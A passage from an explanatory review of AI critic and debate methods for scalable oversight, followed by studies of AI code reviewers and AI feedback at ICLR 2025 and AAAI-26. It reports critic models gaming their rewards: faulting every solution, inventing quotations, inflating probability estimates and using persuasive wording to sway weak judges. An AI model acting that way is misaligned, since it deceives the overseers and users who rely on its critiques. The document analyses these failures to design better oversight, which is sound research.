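The rule may also lead proposers to write right answers that look suspicious, because a proposer gets a higher reward when the critic wrongly disputes a right answer than when the critic accepts it. And if the two sides agree on a wrong answer and the judge doesn't notice, neither is penalized. Elasky and colleagues had not yet trained models with these rewards. They had already dropped a version with two proposers, because rewarding each one only for its final answer gave neither a reason to engage with the other.

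The penalty for both sides works only if judges are willing to find both wrong. In a February 2026 post, Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of GPT-5-mini each write a program, and allowed a GPT-5-nano judge to rule that both programs were wrong. When both were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% when the two copies had argued without replying to each other. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge saw two confident sides answering each other's objections and concluded that one must be right.

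Elasky and colleagues later put much of the blame on the benchmark, BigCodeBench, after finding problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task was to list the dates in a range, and its description included both the start and end dates. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters returned ten dates and the judge approved, but the test required nine. A reward based on that test would have penalized the debaters and the judge for reading the instructions correctly.

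A developer could also remove the incentive to bluff by not rewarding the critic at all. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n tests suggest that an untrained critic might be enough, and the pattern held on a second, randomly chosen set of questions. But preliminary training tests by Kenton and colleagues suggest otherwise.

### Fines for false attacks

After the Qwen critic learned to find fault with every solution, its developers suggested a large penalty for any critique that the proposer could show to be unfounded. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the required size of the penalty can be calculated.

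Suppose a false attack convinces the judge with probability w and earns the critic one point. If it fails, the critic pays a fine of f, and if the critic stays silent it earns nothing. The attack earns w − (1 − w)f on average, so it stops paying when

f > w / (1 − w).

Suppose a critic gains one point when a false attack succeeds and is fined when it fails. If false attacks succeed 60% of the time, the fine has to exceed 1.5 points to deter them. It has to exceed 9 points if they succeed 90% of the time, and 99 points if they succeed 99% of the time. A small fine therefore works only if the judge is rarely fooled.

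Large fines for every objection that fails to convince the judge also silence honest critics. With a fine of 9, a critic that has found a real bug should report it only if the judge is at least 90% likely to believe it. A fine can separate true objections from false ones only if the judge believes the true ones more often. Any fine between 1.5 and 4 will work if the judge accepts 80% of true objections and 60% of false ones, but no fine will work if the judge accepts 90% of both.

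A rule that fines only the attacks the proposer exposes would not penalize true objections, but the fine would have to be larger. If the proposer can expose half of the failed attacks, the minimum fine at w = 0.6 doubles from 1.5 to 3.

Random audits could help when the judge is gullible. Suppose experts check one critique in ten, whatever the judge decided, and a critic caught making a false attack is fined instead of rewarded. If the judge believes a false attack with probability w, making one loses reward on average once the fine exceeds 9w times the reward for a successful attack. A fine just over nine times the reward is therefore enough even if the judge believes everything. True objections pass the audit. However, audits take up expert time, which critics are supposed to save, and they don't help with questions that the experts can't settle.

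### Quotations that a program checks

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a weakened judge, and the critic invented quotations. A program can catch these with little compute by searching the source for each quoted passage and marking any that don't match.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used verified quotations in debates where the judges couldn't read the passage. With the most persuasive debaters, people reached the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. These results measure debate as a whole, so they don't show how much verifying quotations contributed.

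A match proves only that the words exist, not that the critic describes them correctly, and a "verified" label might make the judge trust the description too. The check can't help when the flaw is an omission. With code, a developer can also run the input that the critic says will cause a crash, as the validator in *RLAC* does.

### The last word and late commitment

The Qwen critic had the last word, which let it surprise the proposer with new arguments after the proposer's only reply. The critic's developers suggested that both sides write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither can respond to the other's final point.

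This alone wouldn't prevent the ambush, because the proposer would still write its closing statement before seeing the accusation. The critic would also have to raise its objections earlier, or the judge would have to ignore any it first made at the end.

Elasky and colleagues use simultaneous speeches and make the critic commit to a position before the speeches begin. They didn't compare this with speaking in turn. The judge reads the critic's speech second in each round, so the critic may still gain some advantage from the order. Since removing the speeches barely changed the verdicts, their experiments provide little evidence about closing statements.

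Making a critic commit early to a rival answer can backfire, as an experiment with images shows. Two programs chose which four of a picture's 36 squares to show a weak judge. One program named what the picture showed, such as the digit 7, and the other opposed it. The researchers didn't want the opponent to criticize without committing to an answer, so in some versions it had to name one too.

When the opponent named its answer immediately, it often did best by giving the same answer as the other debater, and then neither side gained anything by revealing useful squares. The judge identified 58% of handwritten digits, compared with 61% when the squares were chosen at random. When the opponent could wait until all four squares were visible, it had a reason to reveal useful ones, and the judge's accuracy rose to 88%.

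Late commitment fixed the problem that early commitment had caused, but debate still wasn't the best option. Accuracy was 92% when the opponent only attacked and 96% when there was no opponent. When the judge could see what the programs had claimed, accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every version. The researchers recommend trying late commitment in more realistic debates, but nobody seems to have tested it with language models. With a written critique, late commitment could again let the critic ambush the proposer, unless the critic had to present all its evidence before the proposer's last reply.

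### Telling the judge to discount rhetoric

The easiest rule to add is an instruction to the judge to ignore persuasive language. The sceptical judge prompt that Elasky and colleagues used for code contained something similar. It warned the judge about the proposer's defence and told it to trace the program, to reject the program only if the judge had a concrete failing input, and to lean towards approval when in doubt.

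Removing these four instructions helped the smaller Qwen judge and hurt the gpt-oss judge, but part of the harm may have been unrelated to rhetoric. In debates, the share of gpt-oss verdicts in a readable format fell from over 99% to 87%, apparently because the instructions had also helped the judge structure its output. The researchers removed all four at once, so it's unclear which ones mattered. None of the four mentions emphatic language in a critique, so the results are only indirect evidence about telling a judge to ignore such language.

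Telling the judge to be cautious also affected different models differently in tests by Cai and colleagues. Changing the order of the judge's work looks more promising than warning it. Tapwal and colleagues did this by requiring the judge to quote evidence before giving scores.

### Separating the case from the estimate

A critic whose job is to attack an answer can't also give the judge its own assessment. One solution is to ask it for both the strongest case against the answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong. For the averaging program, the case might be that an empty list causes a crash, and the estimate might be 5% because the user promised the list would never be empty. The judge's verdict would determine the reward for the case, and a Brier score would determine the reward for the estimate.

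Nobody appears to have tested this split with separate rewards. The closest example is Elasky and colleagues' critic, which decides whether it agrees before arguing. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own score at classifying answers, with or without the later speeches. This suggests the judges benefited mainly from the critic's assessment.

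The two rewards can still interfere with each other. If the judge sees the critic's estimate, the critic can strengthen its case by inflating that estimate. Raising an honest estimate of 5% to 50% adds about 0.20 to the critic's expected Brier loss ((0.50 − 0.05)²). If winning the case is worth one point, the critic comes out ahead when the higher estimate raises the judge's chance of rejecting the answer by more than about 20 percentage points. A developer could give the Brier score more weight or hide the estimate from the judge until after the verdict. Either way, scoring the estimate requires known answers to at least some questions.

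### Resolving the disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, drop the contest and borrow from human mediation. Two models share the goal of finding the right answer, and either may change its mind:

1. Each model answers a question independently and explains its reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question on which the disagreement depends.
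3. Each model reconsiders how confident it is, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

The tests used multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set covering over 100 subjects. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models was right at first. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer. Average accuracy was:

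| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Both models argue without interacting | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of models, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing at random would have scored 50%. Always taking the stronger model's answer would have done slightly better than disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude, showing the judge both models' independent arguments also did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

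The judge contributed very little. If T is the share of cases in which the models agree on the right answer, D the share in which they still disagree at the end, and q the judge's chance of choosing correctly between them, the judge's accuracy is roughly

T + Dq.

In debate, T is zero and D is one, so the outcome depends entirely on the judge. In disagreement resolution, D was at most 4%, and when the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Disagreement resolution therefore mostly measures whether two models can settle a question themselves. It has the same weakness as multi-agent debate, where the model that is right may concede.

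This happened often on Humanity's Last Exam. With GPT-4o and Claude, accuracy was about 38% after disagreement resolution, compared with 57% when the judge saw their independent arguments. GPT-4o changed its answers especially often. Across all the questions, 50% of its changes were from wrong to right and 36% were from right to wrong.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that better-calibrated models resolve disagreements more successfully, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. They found Brier scores of around 0.1 for moves that ended on the right answer and around 0.5 for moves that ended on the wrong one. The models could state only high, medium or low confidence, which the researchers counted as 75%, 50% and 25%. A model that always stated high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, close to GLM-4.6's scores. Models that were about as confident when wrong as when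 right would therefore produce the same pattern.

How well the method works also depends on the judge's strength. With GPT-4o and Claude, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did about 3 points worse for stronger ones, which could learn more from the arguments.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to be accurate, and they consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable if one is dishonest. Disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable, since a dishonest model that refuses to concede could take advantage of an honest partner that is willing to. They didn't test this or train models with disagreement resolution. If training rewarded agreement, the models could earn the reward by agreeing quickly. The tests left out questions that both models got wrong, where agreement would be most misleading.

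A critic and proposer could still look for the crux, the one point on which the verdict depends, without having to agree. If they ended by naming it, the judge would know what to check, such as whether dates in the invoice file start with the day.

### Training answers to be easy to check

An older approach changes the proposer's answers instead of the critic's incentives. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues repeatedly trained a prover model to write solutions that a small verifier model could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this game optimises for how easy the reasoning is to check rather than whether the conclusion is true. Clear reasoning should still help a critic, because mistakes are easier to find when the proposer writes out every step.

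Two designs from 2025, prover-estimator debate and *DeepSeekMath-V2*, share parts of this idea but demand more of the checker. Even when a proof is clear and correct, the verifier can make up an error in it, and the second check in *DeepSeekMath-V2* addresses this risk.

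## Critic models in code review and peer review

Programmers and conference reviewers who receive AI critiques have other work to finish and can ignore a critic that wastes their time, whereas the judges in most of the experiments so far only had to assess one answer.

### Why OpenAI's code reviewer lets some bugs pass

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it before someone merges it into the project. OpenAI trained a version of its coding agent, Codex, to comment on pull requests too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they let it miss more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want each comment to maximise

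p × S − V − (1 − p) × F,

where p is the probability that the comment is right, S the cost saved by catching the flaw, V the cost of checking the comment, and F the damage done by a false alarm. The comment is worth posting if the result is above zero, which means that

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through lost concentration and trust. If a crash would take five hours to repair later, the critic should report it even when it is only 10% likely. A complaint about a variable name that would save five minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly true, because checking it takes 10. Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance an "opinionated guess" and let developers change it through instructions.

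Better access to evidence can improve precision and recall together. When GPT-5 could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

Trębacz and colleagues recommend using a different critic for training than for deployed code review. The training critic can be oversensitive, since no developer has to read its false alarms. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended.

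OpenAI reports encouraging figures for its own code reviewer. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

### How often developers act on a bot's comments

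Three academic teams studied review bots in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined four tools built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer, and Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared several AI agents with human reviewers across 300 projects. Each team counted success differently:

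| Study | What counted as success | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later change addressed a specific suggestion, according to an AI model | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% | – |

The rates are not directly comparable with one another or with OpenAI's. Lin and colleagues included only the 31,073 of 332,693 comments that had received a reply, so their results leave out developers who fixed the code without replying or ignored the comment. OpenAI's reviewer is newer than the tools Sun and colleagues studied, and its figures come partly from the company's own engineers.

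Lin and colleagues found that developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to. They rejected 35.8% of comments about the code's correctness as invalid, meaning false alarms, redundant or out of scope. In one example, the developer replied that the suggested change was already in place. For comments about maintainability, the most common reason for rejection was that they didn't match the developer's intentions or the project's practices (31.6%). A critic can avoid some of these rejections by learning the project's conventions.

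Zhong and colleagues found that people's comments were easier to read and more varied than the agents'. People asked questions and explained ideas, while more than 95% of the agents' comments suggested improvements or reported defects. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations started by an agent ended after its first comment. The agents' adopted suggestions were also associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code than people's were. Some of that growth may be clutter, though some may be necessary, such as a check for an empty list.

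### Whether bots save time

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, 89% of whom said they check whether AI comments are valid. Developers who used AI for review also reported slightly more difficulty with reviewing. The survey can't show that AI caused the difficulty, since developers with harder reviews may be more likely to ask AI for help.

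A randomised trial at Meta measured more directly how much time checking adds. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that turns a human reviewer's comment into a proposed code change. Reviewers who saw these proposals spent 5.5% more time looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work as well as the author's. When Meta showed the proposals to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, the extra time disappeared.

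Other companies report faster reviews. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers, in which reviews took less time with the review assistant. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives the reductions as 23% per pull request and 40% per line of code. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) reports that the company's average time to merge has fallen by 58% since it introduced a review bot, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and other changes at the company may have contributed. Reviews can also become faster because people check less carefully, and these figures don't show whether more bugs got through.

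### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

At ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, an AI system criticised the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews could receive feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). About an hour after a review was submitted, the system privately suggested how to make vague comments more specific, pointed to passages in the paper that might answer the reviewer's question, or asked the reviewer to rephrase an unprofessional remark. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

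The system used several copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two drafted feedback, a third combined their lists, and a fourth removed errors and nitpicks. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that offered no constructive suggestion or only repeated what the reviewer had written. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The feedback was a question about whether a table of Llama 2 results answered this. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

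Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. This comparison leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if nobody updated those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points.

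An AI model estimated that reviewers incorporated 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions they received, or about 18%. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The comparison included only reviews where the reviewer had incorporated more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% figure doesn't measure the average effect of sending feedback.

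Feedback also made authors' replies 6% longer and reviewers' answers to them 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that feedback led reviewers to revise their reviews, but it didn't test whether their criticisms became more accurate.

### AI reviews at AAAI-26

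The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave every paper that reached full review an AI review alongside at least two human ones. A system based on GPT-5 reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). It examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance separately, then wrote a review and checked it for unsupported claims. The reviews were labelled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation.

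Authors and members of the reviewing committee returned 5,834 survey responses, rating statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows how much higher the average was for AI reviews than for human ones:

| Statement about the review | Difference |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
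| It gave useful suggestions for presentation | +0.54 |
| It gave useful suggestions for research design | +0.49 |
| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |
| It contained technical errors | +0.22 |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

The AI reviews thus seemed better at finding errors but also more likely to contain errors of their own. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% thought the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

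The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors also supplied 29% of the ratings for AI reviews but 65% of those for human reviews. If authors generally rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, this difference would make the AI look better in the combined results.

In written comments, people most often praised the AI's advice on what to revise. Their most common complaint was that it judged novelty and importance poorly. They also complained about nitpicks, excessive length, and misread equations and tables.

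Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 errors planted in published papers. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same model. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The specialised stage had found 53% of the significance errors, so the final review left out some that the system had already noticed. The test measured recall only. In a separate check of 1,356 references from 100 reviews, a detection tool flagged ten as doubtful or fake, and the researchers found a real mistake in one, which named the wrong venue.

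### What these settings show about wording

None of these studies randomly varied the wording of a critique while keeping its content the same, so their evidence about wording is weaker than the ICLR evidence that feedback leads to revisions.

Specificity has the most support. Sun and colleagues found that developers acted on 23.2% of the bots' valid comments when more than half of the text was code, but on only 4.2% when there was no code. For human comments, the figures were 89.9% and 71.2%. Tools that attached comments to particular lines also did better than those that commented on a whole file. Code may help because it shows exactly what to change, but developers can also copy it without thinking much about whether it is right.

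The evidence on how long reviews should be is mixed. Readers at AAAI-26 found the AI reviews too long. But the ICLR feedback made reviews longer, and researchers who compared the versions usually preferred the revised ones. Sun and colleagues recommend concise comments, but the correlation they report for length (−0.24) is weaker than the 0.3 they treat as meaningful.

People may pay more attention to comments when they receive fewer. At ICLR, reviewers who updated their reviews incorporated a larger share of the suggestions when they had received fewer. In the GitHub study, one tool's comments led to changes 12.8% of the time when developers had requested the review and 6.8% when the tool ran automatically. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of comments, because weaker reviews probably attracted more suggestions, and developers who request a review may already intend to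 act on it.

Severity labels have not been tested here, though the complaints about nitpicks at AAAI-26 suggest a need for them. In the *Level Up!* survey, 15% of developers used AI to decide which comments deserved their attention. Labels would help only if the critic could reliably judge which issues are important, and this was one of the AAAI system's weaknesses.

Politeness is also hard to assess. The ICLR system could object to rude remarks, but nearly all of its feedback was about vagueness, and the researchers report no separate effect of tone. None of these studies varied stated confidence, so the evidence on hedging still comes mainly from the puzzle and question-answering experiments.

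OpenAI, which has a large deployment, advises keeping false alarms low. The cost formula gives a good reason for this advice, but Trębacz and colleagues don't compare how developers behave with noisier and quieter versions of the same reviewer.

### Why acting on a comment doesn't prove it was right

After a review comment, a developer may add an unnecessary check because it takes less time than arguing, or may trust a confident comment without testing it. Developers may also leave a real bug alone because it rarely occurs or a deadline is close. At OpenAI, developers often respond to comments with help from Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. If the model is wrong about the code in both roles, it may report a bug that doesn't exist and then change the code to fix it, and the company's figures would count this as a success.

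More persuasive wording can also raise the acceptance rate without improving accuracy. Suppose a critic makes 100 comments, 60 of them right, and developers act on 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They act on 54 comments. If more forceful wording raises both rates by 15 points, they act on 69. The critic has found no more bugs, and developers now make 18 unnecessary changes instead of 12.

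Low acceptance rates can be misleading too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reviews research on whole pull requests, where an author's relationship with a project's maintainers affected acceptance more than including tests did. In one study, projects merged 37% of bots' pull requests and 73% of people's. Some developers may similarly dismiss a review comment because a bot wrote it. The same review cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that merging is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

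The way companies calculate acceptance can make it look even more like accuracy. OpenHands defines its bot's precision as the share of suggestions that developers incorporate, and counts a pull request without suggestions as perfect. If a bot made no suggestions on half of all pull requests and developers incorporated half of its suggestions on each of the others, its average precision across pull requests would be 75%.

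Lin and colleagues propose filtering out comments that a model predicts developers will reject. This could reduce noise, but a filter trained on developers' replies would also learn their mistakes, and might hide correct objections that developers tend to dismiss.

A better test would randomly assign pull requests to receive an AI review or not, then count the serious bugs found after merging and measure the total time spent on review and repairs. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes at OpenAI now need subsequent bug fixes, but they give no figures or control group. Researchers would also need to check a random sample of comments, including those developers ignored. For code, they could write a test that fails if the reported flaw exists. For a research paper, experts could judge each criticism without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI, or whether the authors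 had accepted it.
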